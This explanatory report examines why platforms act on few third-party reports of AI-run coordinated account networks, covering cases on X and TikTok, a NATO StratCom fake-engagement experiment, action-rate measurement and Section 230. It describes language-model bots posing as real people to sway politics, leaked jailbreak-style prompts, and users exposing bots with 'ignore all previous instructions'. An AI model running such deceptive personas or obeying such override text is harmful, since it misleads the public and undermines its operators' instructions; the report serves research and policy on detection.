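# Why platforms act on so few third-party reports of AI-generated coordinated accounts

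## AI-run account networks and the people who report them

An AI-run account network is a group of social media accounts that pose as separate people but are under common control, with posts written by a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Operators use these networks to make a candidate, a cause or a cryptocurrency look more popular than it is. The large platforms forbid this deception, but outsiders find many of the networks that become public. A third-party report is a notice about such a network that a user, researcher, journalist, company or public body sends to a platform. Platforms often act on only a small share of these reports.

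One well-documented network operated on X during the 2024 US election campaign. In *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, Linvill and Warren (2024) counted at least 686 accounts that had published more than 130,000 posts since 23 January 2024. The accounts had European-sounding names, and many had profile pictures of Donald Trump, traditional families, Christian symbols or soldiers. The average account had only about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, but the accounts posted only replies to real users, so those users' readers could see them. The network supported Trump, attacked four Democratic candidates for the Senate and took sides in two Republican primaries, with more than 2,800 posts on one congressional primary in Arizona. The accounts also replied to posts about football, hockey and baseball, probably as camouflage.

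The operators gave themselves away by failing to filter what the model wrote. In May 2024 one account replied to a senator's post with "I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June the operators switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests, and its name began to appear in the replies along with fragments of its instructions. One fragment included a promise of a $2,000 tip for obedience and a mention of harm to kittens. Linvill and Warren matched it to a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published on a blog.

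A leak of this kind exposes one account, and the researchers still had to connect the accounts to each other. According to Collier's *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, an October 2024 NBC News story, they compared the accounts' metadata, what their replies said and whom they replied to, since several accounts sometimes went after the same target together. X removed many of the accounts after NBC News emailed it for comment. By then the network had grown steadily for about eight months, and Linvill and Warren found no sign in archived data that X had suspended any of its accounts earlier.

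An earlier case was similar. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 posts from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of those accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to humans quoting ChatGPT. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three dubious websites. By following those links, they found 1,140 accounts, which they named the "fox8" botnet after one of the sites. The botnet mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Software built to detect machine-written text could not reliably distinguish its accounts from human ones, but they could be distinguished by their habit of following and reposting each other.

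In both cases, an operator's mistake exposed the network. One of the fox8 researchers later called the coders "a bit sloppy" in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, and noted that the work was done before free academic access to the platform's data ended. Most researchers find such networks by chance or through outside tips, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). The known networks therefore overrepresent careless operators, and nobody outside the platforms can say how many careful ones there are.

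### What the platforms forbid

Public discussion of "AI bots" tends to conflate automation, machine-written text and deception about who is behind an account, although platforms treat the three very differently.

Platforms often allow automation. The April 2026 version of X's *Automation rules* lets developers run accounts that automatically post weather data or news headlines, and X requires such accounts to carry a label. The rules forbid automatic replies to strangers just because they used a certain keyword.

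Machine-written text is often allowed too. The same rules permit AI reply bots if X has approved them in writing beforehand. A person who has ChatGPT polish every post breaks no general rule.

Platforms usually ban deception about who an account belongs to or who controls it. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits "manufactured identities" used to deceive or disrupt, and sets of accounts that push the same content or crowd into the same conversations. It still lets one person hold up to ten accounts for different purposes, and it lets real people coordinate in support of a cause. These rules are newer than the Clemson network. Collier noted that when NBC News reported on that network, X's policies did not explicitly prohibit AI-driven fake accounts. The network would break several of the current rules, since its accounts had invented identities and sent unsolicited automatic replies.

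Platforms call the organised form of this deception coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning that accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the most developed definition. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy limits the term to sophisticated operations in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Earlier versions also required that the operators mainly sought to manipulate public debate. A network like fox8, which sold cryptocurrency, would have fitted that older definition badly, though Meta could have removed it under its broader rules on fake accounts and spam.

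Meta applies the policy regardless of content or ideology, so proof that a language model wrote the posts does not establish a breach. Someone reporting a network has to show that the accounts share an operator who is hiding, but the platform holds the best evidence of that (login records, devices, phone numbers).

### Who reports, and how

Ordinary users report through a menu next to a post or profile, and X directs people to the same menu to report inauthentic accounts. Some users are good at spotting machine-written accounts. DW, the German broadcaster, described users who typed "ignore all previous instructions" followed by a new task. One of them got a supposedly disgruntled Democratic voter to write a poem this way. But the campaign of Abraham Hamadeh, a target of the Clemson network in the Arizona primary, noticed a surge of hostile replies and did not know whom to tell, a spokesperson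 told Collier.

Researchers can use the same menu, write to contacts inside the company, or publish their findings and hope the platform reads them. Having a contact doesn't guarantee that the platform will act. The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of research groups that tracked rumours about US elections, passed some cases on to platforms. The platforms "made their own decisions" and ignored some of the material, DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. These cases were about elections in general, so they are only a comparison for AI-run accounts.

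X's rules also make it harder to report hundreds of accounts. They ban large numbers of duplicate or false reports, which is a sensible defence against users who gang up on an opponent. They let police forces and non-governmental organisations automate their reports, but only with X's prior consent, so a volunteer with a list of 686 accounts would have to report them by hand.

Journalists usually contact the platform's press office. Their request for comment also serves as a report, and a published story may follow.

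Trusted flaggers are bodies certified under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms. Platforms must prioritize their notices, but only those about illegal content. Public bodies such as police forces, regulators and election authorities can send legal requests or use contact points that platforms keep for them. Meta publishes a separate report on material it restricts after someone reports it as violating local law.

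AI developers are the newest group, and the only outsiders who can see the prompts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for high electricity bills. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and published examples of the resulting posts on X. The document does not mention notifying X. A developer can stop operators from using its model, but they can switch to another, as the Clemson network's operators did, and their accounts on the platform stay up until the platform acts.

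### The path of a report

A report passes through six steps: intake, sorting, review, decision, action and reply. Meta has described its process in more detail than other companies have, so most of what follows concerns Facebook and Instagram. The documented failures come from comparable cases, none of which involved a network of accounts with posts written by a language model.

Reporting forms ask for a single account or post and a category such as spam or impersonation, but the evidence for a network lies in how accounts and posts relate to each other. Forty reports on different members of the same network may arrive as unrelated complaints, each about a bland reply to a post on hockey.

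Software then groups identical reports so that staff don't review the same thing repeatedly, and it ranks the queue by importance instead of order of arrival, as Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained. It also sends each item to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Meta ranks items mainly by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. The company introduced the system because reviewers had been spending most of their time on user reports, many of them about minor or harmless posts. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but an AI-run network ranks low under it. The Clemson network's 130,000 posts had collected 3,131 likes in total by mid-September 2024, and each post taken alone was mild, barely spreading and not obviously against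 any rule.

Moderators may then never review the report. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to examine its moderation decisions, has documented several such cases. Its *Image of gender based violence* (2024) describes a post mocking an injured Syrian activist, which a user reported three times in February 2023. Meta's system automatically closes reports that nobody has looked at within 48 hours, and it did so here. The post stayed up for nearly two years without a human moderator seeing it.

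The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* summarises a March 2026 decision about an AI-generated video presented as showing destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. Six users filed nine reports, and Meta's software sent none of them for human review. The video drew more than 700,000 views, so low reach cannot explain the lack of review. Meta examined the accounts behind the page only after the Oversight Board asked about them. It then disabled three, for misrepresented identity, links to a disabled account and fake engagement. Meta could have found these violations earlier, but the nine reports concerned the video, and its process did not use reports about a post to start an investigation of the accounts behind it.

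Software or a human reviewer decides whether to act on a report. Meta says that when its technology can analyse an item, it makes that decision without human review. Both software and people make mistakes. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes a Holocaust-denying post that was reported six times. Automated systems cleared the post or closed the case four times, and human reviewers cleared it twice. In a network case, the reviewer also has to decide how much evidence is enough, because acting on too little risks suspending a genuine person.

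If the platform finds a violation, it chooses how to respond. X says it can lock an account until the holder supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle, hide posts from search and recommendations, make someone with multiple accounts choose one to keep, or suspend an account permanently. Outsiders can see a suspension but can hardly see reduced reach, so someone who checks a list of reported accounts will count some restricted accounts as untouched.

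Finally, the platform may send the reporter a standard message or not reply at all. X removed many of the Clemson accounts but never answered the email reporting them.

### Breaking the law and breaking the rules

A platform's risk from ignoring a report depends on whether the report alleges a breach of the law or of the platform's own rules.

Many countries use some form of notice and takedown for unlawful material. Copyright is the classic example. A rule called a safe harbour shields a platform from liability for what its users post. Once someone sends a notice that identifies the material and explains why it is unlawful, the platform can no longer claim not to know about it. It must remove the material or risk losing the safe harbour, and a court could then hold it liable along with the user. A platform risks liability if it wrongly keeps something up but usually risks little if it wrongly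 takes something down, so the system favours removal.

A report under the platform's own rules carries no such threat. Those rules are part of the platform's agreement with its users. The company writes and interprets them and decides when to enforce them, and the person who reports a breach generally cannot compel it to act.

Most AI-run account networks don't break the law. A fake persona that praises a candidate is seldom unlawful in itself. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, told Collier that the Clemson network probably broke no law if it was American. Exceptions include networks that run scams, impersonate real people or post illegal threats. Someone reporting one of these can cite the law, but the notice then concerns the fraud or the threat, and the platform may leave the network's other accounts up.

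### Measuring the response

The usual measure is the action rate, the share of reported accounts, posts or notices that the platform acted on within a stated time. The result can vary greatly depending on the unit and deadline chosen.

In an invented example, a research group sends a platform ten notices about three networks with 1,000 accounts in all. Two notices cover a network of 900 accounts, three cover one of 80, and five cover one of 20. Within a week, the platform suspends the whole smallest network and 40 accounts in the middle one, which were reported in two of its three notices. Within 90 days, it also suspends 810 accounts in the largest network, including some from each notice. The same arithmetic applies to any real count.

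| What one counts | Within 7 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that led to at least one suspension | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Accounts suspended | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Networks with at least one suspension | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Networks suspended completely | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

After one week, the platform could truthfully announce that it had acted on 70% of notices, even though 94% of the accounts were still active. Companies have often preferred to count networks. Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy at the time, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that the company had taken down over 50 networks in a year. That number doesn't show how many networks outsiders had reported or how many accounts survived.

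In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Linvill looked for the posts about data centres and found 90, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. These figures count different things, though they all describe the same disclosure, and none is an action rate, which would require a count of what outsiders had reported.

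The case also shows how a report can be credited with suspensions it didn't cause. Linvill considered the posts part of the campaign that OpenAI had made public in June. A researcher who treated OpenAI's publication as the report and checked the accounts in August would have found them suspended and counted the report as a success. But each account had posted only two or three times before X suspended it, so X had probably acted months before OpenAI published anything. An action rate measures what happened to accounts after someone reported them, so it includes accounts that the platform would have removed anyway.

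## How often platforms act on reported fake accounts

No one appears to have measured across platforms how often reports of AI-run account networks lead to action. The closest measurement comes from a recurring experiment by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Its researchers buy fake engagement, report some of the accounts that deliver it, and count how many disappear. Most of these accounts are ordinary commercial spam bots, so the results are only a point of comparison for AI-run accounts.

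### The StratCom experiment

In the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested seven platforms between September and November 2025: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and VKontakte, a Russian network. They registered 28 fake accounts and published 126 non-political posts from them. They then paid ten commercial providers a total of €252 for likes, comments, shares, views and followers, and traced the engagement to 30,011 different accounts.

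Most people who report a network can't be sure that every account in it is fake. These researchers could be fairly confident because they had ordered the likes and comments themselves. If a platform left one of the accounts up, it had probably missed or ignored a fake rather than protected a real person from a mistaken report.

Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers checked which accounts still existed. The platforms had removed 50.4% on average, up from about 13% in 2024 and the highest share in any round so far. VKontakte had removed 96%, X 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. (The executive summary puts X at about half, which was its result in the previous round.) The 50.4% is the unweighted mean of these seven rates, not the share of all 30,011 accounts that were removed.

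The researchers then reported a sample of the fake accounts. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. Facebook had removed the largest share, while X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. The other results appear only in a chart, which the trade publication PPC Land read as 23% for Bluesky and roughly 8% for YouTube, 7% for TikTok and 5% for Instagram. The mean of the seven rates is about 10%. PPC Land wrongly gives the interval as five weeks. The researchers don't state how many accounts they reported on each platform, so a small difference such as the one between X and VKontakte may be due to chance.

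A five-day deadline is reasonable because fake engagement is delivered quickly. Within 72 hours, the sellers had delivered about three quarters of what the researchers ordered, so a platform that takes five days to act on a report removes the account after most of the engagement has been delivered. That engagement may also remain after the account is removed. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts, but 70% of the fake engagement there was still visible after four weeks. On Bluesky, all of the fake engagement was still visible after the same period.

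Earlier rounds produced even lower figures. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) found that Facebook removed 6% of reported accounts within five days, VKontakte 3.3% and TikTok 0.7%. Of the accounts reported in the 2022 round, only 11.3% on X were still active, compared with 54–67% on VKontakte, Facebook and Instagram and 82–95% on YouTube and TikTok. A longer deadline would therefore improve X's result a great deal and TikTok's hardly at all. But after so long, nobody outside X can tell whether it acted on the reports or caught the accounts in a later sweep.

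### Reported accounts are the ones detection missed

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that platforms rely more on their own detection than on user reports when they remove fake accounts. They may well be right, but comparing 50.4% with 10% doesn't establish this, because the two figures describe different accounts. The researchers could report only accounts that had survived for five weeks. By then X had removed the ones it found easy to recognise, leaving those its detection had missed. This selection effect makes the platform look less responsive than it would with a random sample of fake accounts. If X judges reports by much the same signs as its detection system uses, it will usually reach the same verdict again.

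Suppose each platform has 1,000 fake accounts, and someone reports every account that is still active after five weeks. If a platform removes a share *d* of the accounts by itself and then a share *r* of those reported, it removes a total share of *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*. For X, that is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.025, or about 82%. For TikTok, it is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.07, or about 11%. The table gives the results for all seven platforms, assuming the researchers' sample was typical of the surviving accounts.

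| Platform | Removed before any report | Left to report | Action rate on reports | Removed after a report | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 960 | 40 | 2% | 1 | 39 |
| X | 820 | 180 | 2.5% | 5 | 175 |
| YouTube | 550 | 450 | 8% | 36 | 414 |
| Bluesky | 550 | 450 | 23% | 104 | 346 |
| Facebook | 390 | 610 | 25% | 153 | 457 |
| Instagram | 220 | 780 | 5% | 39 | 741 |
| TikTok | 40 | 960 | 7% | 67 | 893 |

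TikTok leaves 893 of the fake accounts up and X leaves 175, yet TikTok would rank higher on reports alone because it acts on them at nearly three times X's rate. The action rate also depends on when accounts are reported. If the researchers had reported all 1,000 accounts on X on the day of the purchase and waited five weeks, X would have removed at least 820 of them. The researchers could then have published an action rate of 82%, even if no one at X had read the reports.

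The selection effect explains low removal rates better for some platforms than for others. X had only 180 accounts left in this example, and they were presumably hard cases. TikTok had 960 left, almost the whole batch, and it still removed only 7% of those reported. The difficulty of the remaining accounts can't explain that rate or Instagram's 5%.

The operator loses very little when a platform removes reported accounts. The researchers found fake X accounts on sale for 1.3 euro cents each, so replacing the five that X removed after a report would cost 6.5 cents.

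The experiment also had no control group of similar surviving accounts that nobody reported. Some of the accounts that disappeared after a report might have disappeared anyway, and the earlier removal rates allow a rough estimate of how many. If X had removed its 82% at a steady pace over the five weeks, it would have removed about 22% of the remaining accounts in any five days. It removed 2.5% of the reported ones. X evidently made most of its removals early, and the reports led to few more. On TikTok, a steady pace would have removed 0.6% in five days, but 7% of the reported accounts disappeared. On Facebook, the figures are about 7% and 25%. Reports therefore probably had some effect on TikTok and Facebook, though a sweep that happened to fall in those five days would produce the same pattern.

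TikTok's response provided a better comparison than the planned test. TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the findings, and it removed the fake activity from a sample of manipulated posts that the researchers shared with it. It didn't look for similar cases, and it left the fake activity on posts from the same experiment that the researchers hadn't shared. Those posts serve as a control group, and it is hard to see what besides the researchers' message could explain the difference. Contacting the company directly seems to have achieved far more than reporting accounts did, although one test counted activity on posts and the other counted accounts.

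### How far the experiment applies to AI-run accounts

The bots in the experiment mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, with some political and military material, and relied on volume. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts and contributed a chapter to the 2026 StratCom report, compared such bots with newer accounts that use AI-generated text. The older bots interact mainly with each other, forming dense clusters unlike ordinary groups of users. The newer accounts mix with real people by commenting on journalists' and influencers' posts in language that fits the conversation.

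AI-run accounts give a platform fewer suspicious connections to detect, so the 50.4% is probably too high for AI-run networks. The effect on the share of reports that platforms act on is harder to predict. If detection catches fewer AI-run accounts, more of the obvious ones remain for outsiders to find, and a platform that examined the reports carefully would remove a larger share of the reported accounts.

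The researchers' own accounts most resembled an AI-run network. For one invented persona, they stored prompts in a spreadsheet, had an OpenAI model write the posts, and used a commercial service to publish them automatically on several platforms. Two months into the experiment, Bluesky had removed all of the researchers' accounts on its platform and X had removed two of four, both citing inauthentic behaviour. These are too few accounts to estimate a removal rate, and only some of them posted machine-written text.

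### Cases of AI-run networks

The only evidence on real AI-run networks comes from individual cases, most of them on X. The people who exposed these networks seldom counted how many accounts X later removed.

Linvill and Warren looked for the selection effect in the Clemson network, which researchers rarely do. If X had already caught most of a larger network and missed these 686 accounts, archived data should have contained suspended accounts of the same kind, but they found none. Some of the 686 accounts had openly identified themselves as language models, so X had not missed only the hard cases. Collier didn't say how many accounts X removed after NBC News asked about them, so nobody can calculate an action rate.

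A few weeks later, X reacted much faster to a second network. DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that the researcher Elise Thomas found this network shortly before the vote. She recognised it from posts in which accounts refused a request or admitted to being an AI. Some accounts had been active since late June and wrote most of the material, while others spread it. Thomas documented several dozen accounts in a public thread on X and passed them on to OpenAI. X suspended them, and Thomas told DW that it did so "unusually rapidly", which suggests that she was used to slower responses. The thread may have helped because X's staff and everyone else could see it, but X never explained what it did, and DW couldn't reach its press team.

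The largest AI-run network that outsiders have reported is Green Cicada. CyberCX's *Green Cicada Network* (2024) described at least 5,000 X accounts almost certainly controlled by a system based on a language model. The Australian security company linked the system to China and judged that most of the accounts were dormant and that the system was still experimental, since it kept producing malformed posts. CyberCX published its findings in August 2024 so that others could act before the network did any harm. According to TechNadu's *5,000 Fake Accounts on X Controlled by AI Used in Disinformation Campaign*, X had acted sporadically against individual accounts but not against the network as a whole, even where the links between accounts were obvious.

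Eighteen months later, researchers at Clemson found what they took to be the same operation. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes accounts that posed as people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines and posted machine-written comments on each country's politics. The network had 130 accounts, and the operators had hijacked the 27 in the Australian group from real users, according to *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The Australian news site Crikey reported the findings and questioned X. A day after its first story, it reported that X had suspended the network, including all 27 Australian accounts.

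That is the clearest full removal of a reported AI-run network, but it covered 130 accounts of an operation that had once controlled at least 5,000. Slow enforcement also gave the operators time to learn, which an action rate doesn't measure. CyberCX had warned in 2024 that a more mature version of the system would be extremely difficult for anyone except X to detect.

In *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea, an American company that tracks influence campaigns, describes at least 400 accounts on X that praised members of the second Trump administration, usually in replies written within 15 minutes of someone else's post. X suspended at least 70 of them, up to 18% of the accounts Alethea had found, while the company was still investigating. This share doesn't show how often X acts on reports, because Alethea doesn't say that it had reported the accounts, and X may have found them on its own.

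The same network was probably much larger. Antibot4navalny, a group that tracks bots, counted more than 1,360 accounts and credited Clemson and Alethea with the initial discovery, according to The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration*. About 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024, and they had been active for ten months. If both groups were studying one network, Alethea had found less than a third of it, and the 70 suspensions amount to about 5% of the larger total. Someone who reports a network usually knows only part of it, so X could suspend every reported account and still leave most of the network running.

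On TikTok the reported accounts mostly publish AI-generated video, and it is harder to establish that the same people control them. *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), by the European research group AI Forensics, examined 354 accounts that automate their output to find out what TikTok's recommendation system rewards. In one month the accounts published 43,000 posts, most of them made with AI, and drew 4.5 billion views. TikTok labelled less than 1.38% of the material, but the paper's main findings do not include how many accounts it removed. It is also doubtful that the accounts meet the definition of an AI-run account network, since many may belong to unrelated people trying to earn money from views.

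Fake accounts are easy to replace after a platform removes them. *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions*, published by Indicator, a publication on digital deception, lists accounts that posed as news outlets and had 5.5 million followers in total. A few months earlier, Indicator had found 88 accounts that used AI avatars of real journalists. TikTok took down many of the accounts and videos that Indicator wrote about, but Indicator kept finding new ones.

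### Fuller counts from comparable cases

Some groups that report fake accounts track how many of them platforms act on. Their cases aren't known to involve language models, but they show how much platforms' responses to a single reporter or a single list of accounts can vary.

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that monitors elections online, has sent TikTok several lists of accounts. Between May and July 2024 it flagged 116 that used the names or pictures of European politicians and parties without making clear who ran them. The organisation's *The big loophole (and how to close it)* records that TikTok removed 51 of them, or 44%. Part of the disagreement was over fan accounts, which TikTok permits if the account name says that they are fan accounts. One account devoted to the French politician Jordan Bardella broke this rule by saying so only in its description, but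 the organisation had to report it twice before TikTok removed it. TikTok replied that some of the accounts were already under review, so it may have removed some of the 51 even without a report.

A few months later, the same organisation had far more success with TikTok. Before the second round of Romania's presidential election, it reported 47 accounts and TikTok removed 41. Within a week it found another 48, most of them supporting the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu, and TikTok removed 42 of those within a day. Both removal rates were about 87%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules*. The Romanian accounts may have been clearer cases, but TikTok was also under much more pressure. The European Commission had sent it a formal request for information about the election on 29 November, between the two lists.

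Even 87% can overstate how much a platform has done, because the accounts it leaves up may have most of the followers. TikTok left up six accounts from the second Romanian list, including the two largest, which had 38,600 and 32,300 followers. Democracy Reporting International gave follower numbers for about half of the accounts on the list, and these six had more than half of all the followers it listed.

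The best comparison between platforms comes from a list that Meta published in 2023 after breaking up influence operations from China, Turkey, Iran and Russia. The list named the accounts and web domains that the operations used elsewhere. A week later, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, checked what the other platforms had done. Reddit had removed 95% of the accounts named on its service, TikTok 62%, Medium 40% and X 10%. Eleven platforms had removed none. The numbers are small (62 accounts on Reddit, 48 on X), and most of the accounts had little or no audience. But all the platforms had received the same kind of evidence from Meta, which could see the operators' activity on its own services. The gap in removal rates must therefore come largely from the platforms.

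### When a journalist asks

X acted on both the Clemson network and the 130 later accounts after a journalist had contacted it, but this doesn't prove that the contact prompted the action. News organisations tend to ask about networks that researchers have already documented in detail, so X may have responded to the quality of the evidence rather than the prospect of bad publicity. The timing is some evidence that the journalists made a difference, because the Clemson network had operated for eight months without a known suspension, and X is unlikely to have discovered it independently just when NBC News asked.

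Meta's list helps separate the two explanations. TikTok's figure was below 62% until The Guardian published a critical story, after which TikTok suspended the accounts linked to China. It left up three accounts linked to Turkey. Meta had named both groups in the same document, but the press had taken an interest only in the Chinese one. The example is telling but limited, since the Alliance for Securing Democracy's figures imply that it involved only about eight TikTok accounts.

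If press attention does work this way, platforms are more likely to act on networks that make a good story. Journalists write more readily about Chinese propaganda or an American election than about a network that promotes a cryptocurrency. Researchers who want a quick removal also have a reason to take their findings to a newspaper first, so the reports with the best evidence may never go through the ordinary reporting process.

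### What platforms remove on their own

X announces much larger numbers for its own sweeps than the few dozen or few hundred accounts on these lists. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, presented the removal as a defence of human conversation against AI. Of X's sweeps, this one is the most relevant to AI-run networks. But an account that replies automatically may have an owner who runs no others, so we can't assume that the 42,000 belonged to one network or several.

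X announced the suspected Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts in August. TNW reported that the announcement drew 3.2 million views, but that the posts about data centres had reached almost nobody and Linvill called the affair a "non-story". X named none of the accounts and did not say what the other 199,800 had been posting. In October, a few weeks before the US midterm elections, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reported further suspensions of accounts that X tied to Iran, China and Russia.

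The August case matters even though the accounts had no audience, because X had probably suspended them before they could attract one, as a good detection system should. Outsiders rarely see such successes. They find the networks that X misses, so their reports will always make X's overall performance look worse than it is. X's announcements have the opposite bias, since the company chooses which sweeps to publicise and nobody can check how many accounts it overlooked. In February 2026, Fergus Ryan, an analyst at ASPI, criticised X executives, including Bier, for speaking of interference by millions of accounts without publishing their method or any data.

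One independent study, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), reports both how many coordinated accounts it found and what share of them X had suspended. It examined accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese but had posts that X had classified as Japanese. It counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts used wordings that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. It found 734,173 such accounts between May 2024 and March 2026, of which X had suspended 96.79%. X had suspended 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts from the same data.

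X can evidently remove fake accounts on an enormous scale, and as far as anyone can tell, it did so here without relying on outsiders to list them. X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so some may have followed reports. The study also can't establish how quickly X acted. The data include about 495 million coordinated posts, so many of the accounts must have been active for some time before X suspended them.

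The accounts were also very crude. Their most common wording appeared in more than 65 million posts. The operators had disguised it with emoji, links and odd spacing, so only 2,327 of those posts were identical as published. Ichikawa and colleagues found the rest by removing these additions. That method doesn't work on text from a language model, which can express the same opinion in different words each time. Alethea's software, for example, easily matches copied posts but had more trouble connecting the company's 400 accounts, whose posts all varied slightly. A 97% suspension rate for accounts that posted copied text is therefore poor evidence of how X handles AI-run networks.

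Even in this favourable case, 22,394 of the coordinated accounts were still active, more than 30 times as many as in the Clemson network. Removed networks also sometimes return. TikTok (2024) reported removing 9,743 accounts from networks it had already broken up and whose operators were trying to come back.

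## What the law requires when a platform is notified

Platforms may act on so few reports because they risk nothing by ignoring them, though this depends on the country and on what the report alleges. In the United States, reporting a fake account has almost no legal effect. In the EU, a report can expose the platform to liability, but only if it identifies something illegal. The UK requires platforms to remove foreign interference, which outsiders can rarely prove.

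### The United States: notice without liability

The main American safe harbour is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its central sentence prohibits courts from treating a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. That sentence doesn't mention what the platform knows, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that a platform keeps this protection even after it is notified.

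The case began in April 1995, when someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from his house in Seattle. Zeran phoned AOL the same day, and an employee assured him the company would remove the post. A new advertisement appeared the next day, and more followed. Zeran kept calling, and AOL's staff told him they would soon close the account that was posting them. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

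Zeran sued AOL over the delay. He argued that AOL was like a bookseller, which can be liable for a defamatory book once it knows what the book contains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson replied that a distributor is just one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects it too. He also thought liability after notice would work badly, because each complaint would force the platform to investigate quickly and make a legal judgment. Since the platform could be liable only for leaving a post up, it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification". A platform that searched for harmful posts would learn of more of them and take on more risk, so it would stop searching. Anyone who disliked a post could also put the platform at legal risk simply by complaining.

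These objections are serious and also apply to fake accounts. If a report made the platform liable, people could silence an opponent by reporting them as a bot. But the ruling also left Zeran without a remedy against a company he had warned repeatedly. He could still sue whoever wrote the posts, but that person was anonymous, as the operator of an AI-run network usually is.

Section 230 separately protects platforms that voluntarily remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Courts have also applied its central sentence to removals, so a genuine user suspended by mistake has little chance of winning damages. Under American law, a platform is therefore rarely liable for leaving a fake account up or for taking one down, and fear of lawsuits from wrongly suspended users is a poor explanation for platforms' caution.

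A platform can, however, become liable by making a promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had set up fake profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details. Yahoo didn't answer her written reports, but just before a local news programme was due to cover the story, a Yahoo executive phoned her and promised that the company would deal with the profiles. She sued when they were still up about two months later. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim but not her claim that Yahoo had broken a promise. This gives platforms a legal reason to reply noncommittally, or not at all, to people who report fake accounts.

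Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims. The criminal exception is little help against fake accounts, because prosecutors would have to show that the platform itself committed a crime, and ignoring a report is rarely a crime.

Courts have narrowed the protection in other ways. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered thousands of lawsuits accusing Meta of harming young people through addictive design. According to FindLaw's text of *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a company must generally wait for a final judgment to appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* pages, objected that the law's main benefit had been to end weak cases early, before legal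 costs pushed websites into removing lawful posts. The ruling could make it more expensive for a platform to win, but it doesn't change the legal effect of reporting a fake account.

### What repeal would change

Some members of Congress want to abolish Section 230. In December 2025, ten senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the law two years after enactment, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). A House bill would end the protection after 31 December 2026. As of April 2026, it had no cosponsors and had seen no action since its referral to a committee, according to Legisletter's bill summary, *H.R. 6746* (2026).

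Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the Senate bill had not reached the floor by spring 2026. By November, Durbin was promoting a narrower measure that would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Section 230 remains in force, and any bills that this Congress hasn't passed will lapse in January, when Durbin retires.

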